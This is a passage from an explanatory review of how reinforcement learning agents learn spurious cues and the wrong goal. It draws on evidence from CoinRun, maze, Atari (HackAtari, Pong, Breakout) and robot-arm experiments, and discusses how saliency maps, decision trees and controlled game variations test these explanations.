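The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. In practice, the team built the subtraction into the next layer's weights. Each feature depended almost entirely on one of the 32 numbers, so the edit was nearly the same as switching that number off.

They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it:

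| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left deaths from other causes roughly unchanged. Those other deaths serve as a control, because an edit that simply damaged the network would have raised them too. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised deaths from right-moving ones, from 0.12% to 0.97%. The team points out that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have missed some of these enemies while they were still moving left.

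If the feature were the agent's only way of detecting buzzsaws, removing it should have been as deadly as making the buzzsaws invisible. The last row shows that it produced only 39% of the increase (12.39 points out of 31.83), so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the tools had not identified. The team repeated the procedure but could not make the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

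The same edit would be a good way to test whether the agent responds to the coin. An agent that only runs to the right should do just as well without its coin feature when the coin is in its usual place.

### Over a thousand agents in a small maze

The two CoinRun agents agreed, but agents that agree on one test can still differ. Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained chose the yellow gem over the red line, but the same agents disagreed with each other when the line was green. This difference between them already existed but was mostly not visible with the original pair of objects.

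Simplifying the maze cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, which made such comparisons practical. In all, the researchers ran more than 10 million test episodes.

The researchers thought the split came from which colour channel each agent used. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where a yellow line appears only in the red and green channels, a red line only in the red channel, and a green line only in the green channel. Given a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels.

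An agent that relies on the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line on black. If this explanation is right, the agents that most prefer green lines to red lines should also most prefer the gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated, but the first accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected.

The colour channel accounts well for much of the agents' behaviour, but some agents don't fit this explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel and should leave no room for an arbitrary choice. Yet when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. One of them skilfully pursued a blue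 line when the alternative was a green one, although nothing blue had ever earned it a reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain the split.

Differences between seeds also limit the CoinRun results. The 114 runs through the permeable wall are strong evidence about the agent that made them, but they count as only one observation of what this kind of training produces. If one trained agent fails a trip-wire test in every trial, the share of training runs that produce such an agent could still be as low as 5% (at 95% confidence). If three separately trained agents all fail, the lower limit rises to 37%.

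### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which feature an agent follows. They trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each of the 108 agents in the main analysis on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

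Brown and Young first asked whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the choices with this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Two objects with equal scores each win half the time, and an object that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. When the researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents in this analysis had only seen one object at a time.

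These agents tended to respond more to shape than to colour, the opposite of the original result with the gem, so the preference for colour evidently depended on the set-up. The new images were 128 pixels wide instead of 64, which may have made shapes easier to recognise, but the shapes, colours and mazes also differed.

The order of training also mattered. Agents kept some of their attraction to features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. A trip-wire test on a finished agent may therefore reveal a preference that its latest training doesn't explain. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects. The trends across many sequences are probably not due to the random seed,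 but a difference between two particular sequences may be.

### Training against the shortcut

Moving 2% of the coins worked because the researchers knew what to move. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that doesn't need this knowledge. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can score perfectly on the wrong goal and badly on the right one, as when the cheese is far from the corner.

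They prove that ordinary training can fail when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may purely pursue the wrong goal. For example, this can happen when 2% of the training levels are distinguishing and training gets within 0.02 of the best average. If 90% of levels in later use are distinguishing, and the policy can lose more than 0.5 of reward on each, its average may fall short of the best possible by more than 0.45.

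The proof says what can happen, not what usually does. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to prevent many of the failures.

Their alternative trains on regret:

regret in a level = best possible average reward in that level − the agent's average reward in it

A second program chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it isn't, so the program keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to look for it. In effect, the program searches for trip-wire tests that the agent fails and adds them to the training. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels. In the researchers' grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were better than ordinary training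 at preventing agents from learning the wrong goal, but they sometimes failed.

The method works only if the program can generate distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. A level generator that always puts the coin at the end can't produce a level that shows whether the agent is going for the coin or for the end.

Another approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policy is a decision tree, a branching series of simple checks that a person can follow. Its case study on goal misgeneralisation uses a small grid world where, during training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. A tester can read the tree to see whether it checks the goal's position. If it doesn't, the agent can't be steering by the goal, and the tester knows what to move before running any trials.

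## The motionless opponent in Pong and other simplified Atari games

A readable decision tree also exposed a shortcut in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games. Two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball back and forth. A player gets a point when the other misses, and the first to 21 wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that decide in steps a person can follow. Each agent turns the screen into a list of objects and their positions. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree uses these to choose an action. In the Pong situation they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

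The researchers found that this happens because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the correlation between its height and the ball's is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide to where the ball is. The paddle is still a spurious feature, because only the ball's position determines where the agent needs to be.

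### Hiding and freezing the opponent

To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it go on playing. Their agents fell to about the level of random play, as did ordinary networks trained on pixels. They then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent, so an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent.

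Hiding the opponent is a removal test, with the usual drawback that a court with one paddle is new to the agent. A second variation, LazyEnemy, keeps both paddles on the screen, but the opponent stays still from the time it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. This is a conflict test because the opponent's height no longer matches the ball's. It also makes the game easier, since the opponent starts moving towards the next ball later than usual. The same change would test Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion that their Pong agent exploited a predictable opponent.

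*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for this variation. DQN and its relatives M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN estimate the future reward of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly.

| Player | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
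| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with a list of objects | 19 | −20 |
| People with under an hour's practice | −15 | −12 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 |

Five of the six pixel agents went from winning, most of them easily, to losing badly. The sixth, IMPALA, had only a small drop, which is within the margin of error.

The agent that received a list of objects gives the most useful result. Its input included the ball's position as numbers, so it can't have failed to see the ball, and the opponent stood where it could have stood in any normal game. Only the combination of the ball's and the opponent's positions was new, yet the agent lost almost every point, as one would expect if it had learned to use the opponent's position in place of the ball's.

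### What the importance maps left out

Before these tests, Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps (also called saliency maps) of PPO and DQN agents playing normal Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looks like good play, since a skilled player would watch all three.

However, a skilled player watches the ball to know where to go and the opponent to know where to aim, whereas an agent with the shortcut watches the opponent to work out where the ball is. Covering the opponent's paddle would change the output of both, so both maps would be bright there. The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered, but they could not show what the agent used the opponent's position for.

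The decision tree did contain this information, because it showed which comparison the agent was making. But the tree describes only that agent, so the evidence that pixel agents had learned the same shortcut comes from their scores when the opponent was hidden or frozen.

### HackAtari

The frozen opponent is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not publicly available, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. To freeze the opponent, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

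Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 17 games. The main text of their paper says they used 30 variations, but the appendix lists 32. They trained or collected agents that had learned only on the normal games, most of them for 200 million frames, and measured how much worse they did on each variation:

performance change = (gain over random play in the variation − gain over random play in the normal game) ÷ gain over random play in the normal game

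For DQN in Pong, the gain over random play falls from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%.

Every type of agent did worse on average. Even IMPALA, whose average stayed above that of expert human players, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. But when the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000.

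Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels generally lost less performance. The concept-bottleneck agents lost the least on average, with drops of less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But some of them already scored poorly in the normal game. In River Raid they scored 2,230, against 16,186 for the pixel-based PPO agent, and in Kangaroo they scored nothing in either version. Changing colours barely affected the object-based agents, but most changes to the rules or layout still lowered their scores.

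Kangaroo also shows that a large drop in score does not always come from reliance on a spurious feature. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But Delfosse and colleagues had already found that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey. The agent had learned to do what the game rewarded, so the fault was in the reward. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their concept-bottleneck agents learned to complete the level.

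### How people did on the same changes

To find out whether the variations were easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the normal game for 15 minutes, then played a variation for another 15.

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, for example from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo without dangers. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where a new maze lowered them from 997 to 674. Measured against random play, people's scores fell by about 37% in that maze, compared with 98% for the pixel-based PPO agent.

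Some of the players' improvement may come from practice, because everyone played the variation last and no comparison group played the normal game twice. The averages are also uncertain, since only eight or nine people played each game. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in nine games, although requiring no overlap is a strict standard when the same people played both.

Some variations also changed how many points were available. In Asterix, replacing the hero with Obelix raised even the random-play score from 219 to 2,063. The formula subtracts that score but does not rescale the rest, so part of the human gain in that game probably does not come from adapting well.

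The people were also beginners, whereas the agents had trained for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Beginners have few fixed habits to unlearn. Testing expert players would show whether long practice on one version makes people less flexible too. The researchers avoided professional players because such players might do well on any game, making adaptation hard to measure.

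### Stopped cars in Freeway

In Freeway, a chicken that can move only up and down gets a point each time it crosses a busy road. HackAtari includes two versions in which every car stands still. The cars are in different places in each version, and the paper labels one of them "edge". In another version, the cars move normally but are all black.

| Version | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
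|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Black cars | 10 | 18 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Stopped cars | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped cars, "edge" | 6 | 34 | 39 | 11 | 0 | 40 |

People averaged 18 points in the normal game and 36 with the cars in the first stopped arrangement, so the stopped cars did not block the way across. Four agents scored zero or close to it. They may have learned to time their crossings by the movement of the cars and been unable to start without it.

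The "edge" version rules this out for C51 and M-DQN, which crossed more often than in the normal game even though the cars weren't moving. PPO also did very well in this version after doing badly in the other. Whatever stopped these agents depended on where the cars stood.

The agents may have learned to wait for any car close to the chicken's path to pass, because such a car was nearly always dangerous in training. People know that a parked car won't run them over, but the agents had trained only on games in which the cars moved. This explanation doesn't fit IMPALA, though, which did well in the first arrangement and badly in the second. A tester could check the explanation by moving a single stopped car towards the chicken's path in small steps and recording when the agent stops crossing.

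The black cars act as a rough control because they change the picture without changing the game. PPO dropped 6 points with them and DQN dropped 17, so an unfamiliar appearance alone can account for a good part of some drops.

### Shifted shields in Space Invaders

The change in Space Invaders is much smaller. HackAtari moves the shields that protect the player's ship 1 or 3 pixels to the right, which people often don't notice.

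| Shields | DQN | M-DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,173 | 6,183 | 3,225 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| Moved 1 pixel | 1,314 | 2,863 | 3,853 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
| Moved 3 pixels | 475 | 820 | 1,037 | 1,158 | 8,252 |

Scores in this game vary a lot. When the shields were moved by 1 pixel, only DQN's score dropped by more than the uncertainty, and only slightly more. When they were moved by 3 pixels, DQN, M-DQN and i-DQN clearly got worse, while the smaller drops of PPO and IMPALA could be due to chance. People averaged 238 points with the normal shields and 287 with the shields moved by 3 pixels.

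DQN's performance dropped by 89% after the shields shifted by 3 pixels, which greater difficulty can't plausibly explain. The agent may use the shields as landmarks to judge its own position, or it may have memorised places from which it can fire past them. The shift may also disturb the network in a way that isn't specific to shields. Standard preprocessing shrinks the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, so a 3-pixel shift becomes one of about 1.6 pixels and changes the brightness of pixels along the shields' edges.

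### Does a drop prove a shortcut?

Delfosse and colleagues simplify games to solve a problem with earlier tests. If a tester makes a game harder and an agent does worse, the agent may have learned the right things but found the new game too difficult. If the agent does worse when the game is made easier, difficulty can't be the reason. The researchers conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons".

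This conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone. The agent's score could also have dropped because a network can behave unpredictably when its input is unlike anything in training, whichever features it relied on before. People see the same unfamiliar pictures and don't get worse, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because they already know about cars, doors and moving objects and can work out what has changed. Their scores show that the variation is easy for someone with this knowledge, not that the agent could have learned what it needed from the normal game.

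Unlike people, the pixel-based PPO agents see the game in grey, where a recoloured object can fade into the background. When HackAtari turned the player's boxer red in Boxing, all six pixel agents fell from between 77 and 99 points to just below zero, about the level of random play. They may have been unable to find their own boxer or confused it with the opponent. A person playing the game can identify their boxer by seeing which figure responds to the controls.

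Newer experiments show that an unfamiliar input can by itself sharply reduce an agent's performance. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and then shifted the whole picture, without cutting anything off or moving any object relative to the others. The pixel-based PPO agent lost 88% of its performance. A PPO agent given a list of objects lost at least 85% when they changed only the order of the list.

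Reliance on screen position or list order could fairly be called a shortcut too, but if every sensitivity counts as one, a drop in the score no longer shows much about what the agent learned. The more specific claim about Pong is that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball. The readable tree and the agent that received exact positions support this claim much better than the drop does.

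Derstroff and colleagues also complicate the finding that lists of objects make agents more robust. On HackAtari variations of 10 games, their pixel-based agent's performance fell by only 7%, while the performance of two agents with lists of objects fell by 30% and 62%. Those lists gave each object's position on the screen. When the lists gave positions relative to a chosen object, usually the player, the losses shrank to 4% and 7%. How a list describes the scene therefore seems to matter more than whether the agent has one.

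Their pixel-based agent's small loss contrasts with the large losses in the 2025 study. The two studies used different sets of games and measured performance against different baselines, and the 2025 agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million. Any of these could explain the difference, so neither average is a general measure of how brittle Atari agents are.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) partly replicated these findings in *JAXtari*. They rewrote Atari games as new programs and tested PPO agents on modified versions of 15 of them. Most modifications, including simplifications, lowered the agents' scores. In several games, the agents failed when only the appearance of objects changed. The agents and game programs were new, but the researchers overlap with the HackAtari team, so this is not an independent check. They also warn that some modifications change a game's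 difficulty or its best strategy, and recommend reporting these separately from purely visual changes.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

An agent that relies on a particular feature should make predictable mistakes. In Pong, the tester could record where the agent puts its paddle as well as whether it wins the point. The two explanations then lead to different predictions:

| Change | If the agent finds the ball by the opponent's paddle | If any unfamiliar picture disrupts the agent |
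|---|---|---|
| Add a motionless block, the size of a paddle, at the edge of the screen | Plays as usual | Plays worse |
| Draw the opponent 20 pixels higher than it really is | Puts its own paddle too high | Misses in no consistent direction |
| Freeze the opponent while the ball approaches | Stays near the opponent's height | Misses in no consistent direction |

The block is the control condition. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar control in Breakout, pairing a colour change to the bricks with a colour change elsewhere that covers a similar number of pixels. An agent could have both problems. It would then play worse with the block and also put its paddle too high when the opponent is drawn too high.

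For a stricter control, the tester could train a second group of agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent plays normally but its picture moves up and down at random. Like the control agents in the hint-pixel study, these agents would see the same kind of object without being able to learn anything from it. A frozen opponent would be new to both groups. If only the agents from the normal game failed against it, the shortcut would be the likely cause. If both groups failed, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

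This control used to take a lot of computing time because it requires training many new agents. Delfosse and colleagues report that in their rewritten games, a PPO agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

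## Attention measured through training in Breakout, Pong and a button task

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Charlotte Beylier, Hannah Selder and colleagues measured what agents attended to throughout training, then changed some of the objects that received the most attention. The agents have no attention weights, so "attention" here means saliency. The changes tested predictions based on these measurements. For example, if an agent attends mostly to the bricks in Breakout, changing the bricks should hurt its play. Researchers seldom test such predictions, and most of the 46 claims about saliency in the survey were untested.

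### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The researchers made most of their saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method takes the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It then does the same for the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give this rule for each step:

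relevance of neuron i = Σ (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j, summed over the neurons j in the next layer

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8, and two neurons in the previous layer contributed 3 and 1 to its activity, those two receive relevances of 6 and 2. No relevance is lost between layers, so the pixels' relevances add up to the network's output.

For the Atari and Pong agents, Beylier and colleagues used a version of the rule that counts only positive contributions. An input that lowers a neuron's activity gets no relevance through that neuron. The maps can therefore miss an object that matters because it makes an action less likely.

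### The attention profile

A saliency map covers one image, so the researchers combined many maps into an "attention profile" with one number per object. They first listed the objects in each game and labelled their pixels. In Breakout, the objects were the ball, paddle, bricks and displayed score.

They then applied LRP in two stages. The first stage runs from the output to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons, and keeps the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 90% of the relevance. The second runs from each of these neurons back to the pixels. The profile multiplies the results:

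h(object) = average over images of Σ (relevance of neuron k to the output × relevance of the object's pixels to neuron k)

The sum covers the neurons kept in the first stage, and the average covers 50 images.

In an invented example, two neurons account for 60% and 40% of the output. The first gets 90% of its relevance from the ball and 10% from the bricks, and the second gets 25% from the ball and 75% from the bricks. The attention to each object is

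h(ball) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64

h(bricks) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.36

The attention profile sums over all of an object's pixels, so large objects tend to score higher. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong substantially raised attention to it, even in untrained networks, which had no strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure for Breakout avoids much of this problem by dividing the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average for the whole image. The attention profile is better for comparing two agents on the same images than for comparing the bricks with the much smaller ball.

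### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates a range of possible future rewards. Early in training, before their play noticeably improved, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. Later the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted attention back to the bricks.

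The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the effect:

change in performance = (reward with the change − normal reward) ÷ normal reward

A result of −1 means the agent lost everything, and 0 means the change made no difference. The control was to recolour the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels.

| | DQN | QR-DQN | A2C | PPO |
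|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal score | About 200 | About 400 | About 400 | About 400 |
| Attention to the bricks | About 60% | About 60% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Change with recoloured bricks | Close to −1 | Close to −1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Change with recoloured score and wall | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

This test is well designed. The recoloured score and wall show that not every change to the picture made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail. The A2C and PPO agents show that the game was still playable with the new bricks. QR-DQN scored as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its reward there did not reveal its weakness.

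The bricks are relevant to the game because the player has to hit them, so an agent that attends to them may be aiming. The test shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depended on how the bricks looked, but it doesn't show that they attended to something irrelevant. The profile could not have distinguished an agent that used the bricks' positions from one that used their colour, because the same pixels show both.

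The new bricks may also have been hard to see, as with the recoloured boxer in Boxing, because these agents receive grey images too. The change appears as "brick occlusion" in one of the paper's captions.

The four algorithms also fall into only two groups, which differ in more than their attention. DQN and QR-DQN choose actions by estimating future reward, which in Breakout depends partly on the remaining bricks. This alone could make bricks more important to these two algorithms.

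A further experiment addresses part of this problem by varying the size of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse many times as they learn. The buffers held between 100 and a million steps. Attention to the bricks reached about 60% with large buffers and was as low as about 25% with small ones. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with the recoloured bricks, at a similar level of normal play. This comparison is better evidence for a link between attention and failure because the algorithm stays the same. However, it averages only three agents per setting, the effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and buffer size may affect attention and robustness separately.

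A tester could learn more by recolouring the ball as well as the bricks. If attention predicts failure, the A2C and PPO agents' scores should fall more than the DQN agents' scores when the ball changes colour, and less when the bricks do. If the DQN agents' scores fall more in both cases, those agents may just be more brittle overall.

### Do the maps depend on the method?

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) casts doubt on LRP itself. It examines the rule that counts only positive contributions, and finds that the calculation converges towards a rank-one matrix as it passes through more layers. Such a matrix gives the same map, apart from its overall strength, whichever neuron the calculation starts from. The problem may be milder for the game-playing agents, which have only four layers between the pixels and the last hidden layer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through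 Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues in partial defence that maps of this type can be reliable, in that covering the highlighted areas matters, even though the maps barely change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main measurements with blurring and two gradient-based methods. All three also showed DQN and QR-DQN attending strongly to the bricks, so this result does not depend on LRP, though the exact percentages do. In Pong, each of the other methods placed more than 60% of the relevance on the background, whereas LRP placed most of it on the objects. The researchers count this in LRP's favour because its maps are sharper. But a sharper map isn't necessarily more accurate, and an agent might be using something in the background.

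### Two balls in Pong

For the second set of experiments, the researchers wrote three versions of Pong to find out how rewards affect attention. The first has the usual single ball. The second adds an extra ball that earns no points. In the third, the agent gains a point each time it hits the extra ball and loses one each time it misses.

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they had to choose between two balls. Both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could hit only one.

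The agents most often hit the ball they attended to most. This was the extra ball if it had earned them points, and the main ball if it hadn't. Both preferences could have been predicted from the rewards alone, so they are weak evidence that attention adds anything to the prediction.

The result for agents whose extra ball was worthless is more informative. They still gave the ball some attention and sometimes hit it in the test. Based on the rewards alone, one would have expected them to ignore it, but the attention profile correctly suggested that they would not. A stricter test would check whether, among these agents, those that gave the extra ball more attention also hit it more often.

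The paper says that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences, but the appendix it cites doesn't report which balls the agents hit. The researchers trained 20 new agents per version with the colours swapped, and they report that the attention profiles stayed similar. This shows that attention follows the rewards under either colour scheme, but not what an agent does if the colours are swapped after training.

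The swap also barely changed the agents' input. One ball is nearly white and the other is yellow, but the agents receive greyscale images. By the usual conversion formula, the nearly white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball about 226.

Another possibility is that the agents told the balls apart by the opponent's height, since the program makes the opponent follow the main ball up and down. Agents used the same cue as a shortcut in ordinary Pong. A tester could check this by drawing the opponent level with the extra ball during the choice test. If an agent then switched balls, it would be relying on the opponent to identify them.

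### The displayed score in Pong

The 2024 study tested another prediction based on attention. Agents that earned points from both balls attended to the displayed scores more than the other agents did. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf therefore repeated the choice test with every combination of scores from 0 to 40 for the agent and 0 to 20 for the opponent. They used the same 100 trials for each of the 861 combinations, so only the displayed numbers differed.

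The numbers affected which ball the agents hit, but the effect varied among the 50 agents. One group mostly hit the main ball until their own score neared 40, then tended to hit the extra ball. The game ends when the agent reaches 41 points, so these agents may have learned to delay the end while they could still collect points from the extra ball. Another group's preference depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

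Here the researchers used the attention data to decide what to change, and the agents' behaviour showed that the change mattered. Their behaviour also showed how they used the score, which the attention profile could not show. The size of the effect is less clear, because the researchers rescaled each agent's choices before comparing them. On this scale, a small shift in an agent with steady preferences can look as large as a complete reversal in another.

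### Moving buttons

The last experiment uses a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display shows a colour, and the agent has four seconds to press the matching one of four buttons. The agent receives images and proprioception, which is information about the arm itself, such as its joint angles.

When the buttons were always in the same places, agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. The researchers suspected that the agents checked the display for the colour and then reached for a remembered position without using the image of the buttons. To test this, they trained other agents with buttons that moved randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group).

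However, the agents with moving buttons had hardly learned the task. They averaged −4.5 points, while those with fixed buttons averaged 76.4. The difference in attention may therefore come from the need to find the buttons, as the researchers propose, or from comparing beginners with skilled agents. It would be fairer to train both groups to the same score, or to use the fixed-button agents from an early stage when they also scored about −4.5. When the researchers repeated the measurement with a gradient-based method, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically conclusive.

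Training new agents is also an indirect way to find out what the original ones had learned. A trip-wire test would move the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones and record where it presses. An agent that presses the old position relies on memory, while one that follows the button can use vision, even if the profile shows little attention. Relying on memory would not be a mistake in the training task, where the remembered position was always correct.

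### Cues that nobody labelled

The profile measures attention only to objects that someone has listed. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of labels can bias the results and hide relations such as distances and speeds. They also used only images in which every listed object was present and none overlapped, so the profile does not describe what agents attend to when an object is missing.

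Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a photograph classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the picture. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs, but nobody had noticed it in the collection of 9,963 images. An attention profile for "horse", "rider" and "fence" would have counted the tag as background. LRP maps of single images revealed it because they cover every pixel. The team then removed the tag from horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's response, and added it to a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier called a horse.

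The same team also looked for unexpected strategies by using a program to sort the maps into groups with similar patterns. This led them to notice that a second network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images, which they had missed when they inspected the maps by eye. Sorting requires no list of objects, but a person still has to interpret the groups. It would also miss any cue that the saliency method fails to highlight, a weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found especially with background blur. A simple precaution for the attention profile is to report the share of relevance that falls outside all the labelled objects, since a large share could mean that a label is missing.

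### What a match with human gaze proves

Guo and colleagues also trained PPO agents on six Atari games and tracked how closely the agents' saliency maps matched the model of human gaze. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. In the five games where the agents learned to score, this similarity was itself correlated with the game score, at 0.813 on average.

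The last figure comes from comparing the same agents at successive stages of training, and almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that good agents attend to the right things. Comparing finished agents from different algorithms avoids this problem. The average correlation in that comparison was lower, at 0.631, and ranged from 0.298 in Frostbite, which is not statistically significant, to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man.

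The resemblance was also modest. The correlation was 0.320, so the gaze model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the agents' maps. By comparison, maps from agents trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.924 with each other. Part of the gap comes from errors in the gaze model, whose correlation with recorded human gaze was 0.562.

Agents can also attend to the right object and still fail. In one Breakout frame, an agent attended to the ball much as a person would but missed it, although the ball was still within reach. In a Seaquest frame, the agent's attention map and the gaze model both highlighted the empty oxygen bar, yet the agent did not surface in time. Guo and colleagues interpret such cases as good perception with a bad policy. That is plausible, but the maps don't show that the agent had learned what an empty bar means.

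A difference from human gaze also doesn't prove that an agent is attending to the wrong things. People can remember how many lives they have left without looking, so an eye tracker misses some of the information they use. Guo and colleagues found that agents attended more to the number of lives in Breakout when their training gave more weight to distant rewards. This makes the agents' attention maps look less like human gaze, even though the number of lives is relevant to the game.

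A match in location also cannot show which property of an object the agent uses. A person who opens the door when the lamp is green and an agent that opens it for any lamp on the left may attend to the same pixels. Guo and colleagues, like Atrey and colleagues, recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game.

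## Driving and robot policies that follow the wrong cue

Most of the agents described so far learned from rewards, but driving programs and robots often learn by imitation. An expert demonstrates a task, and a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes policies that perform a task worse when given more information, even though they may predict the expert's actions better.

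### The brake light

In the researchers' thought experiment, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and a second learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the first network brakes only when the light is on, even though braking is what turns the light on. The second can't see the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

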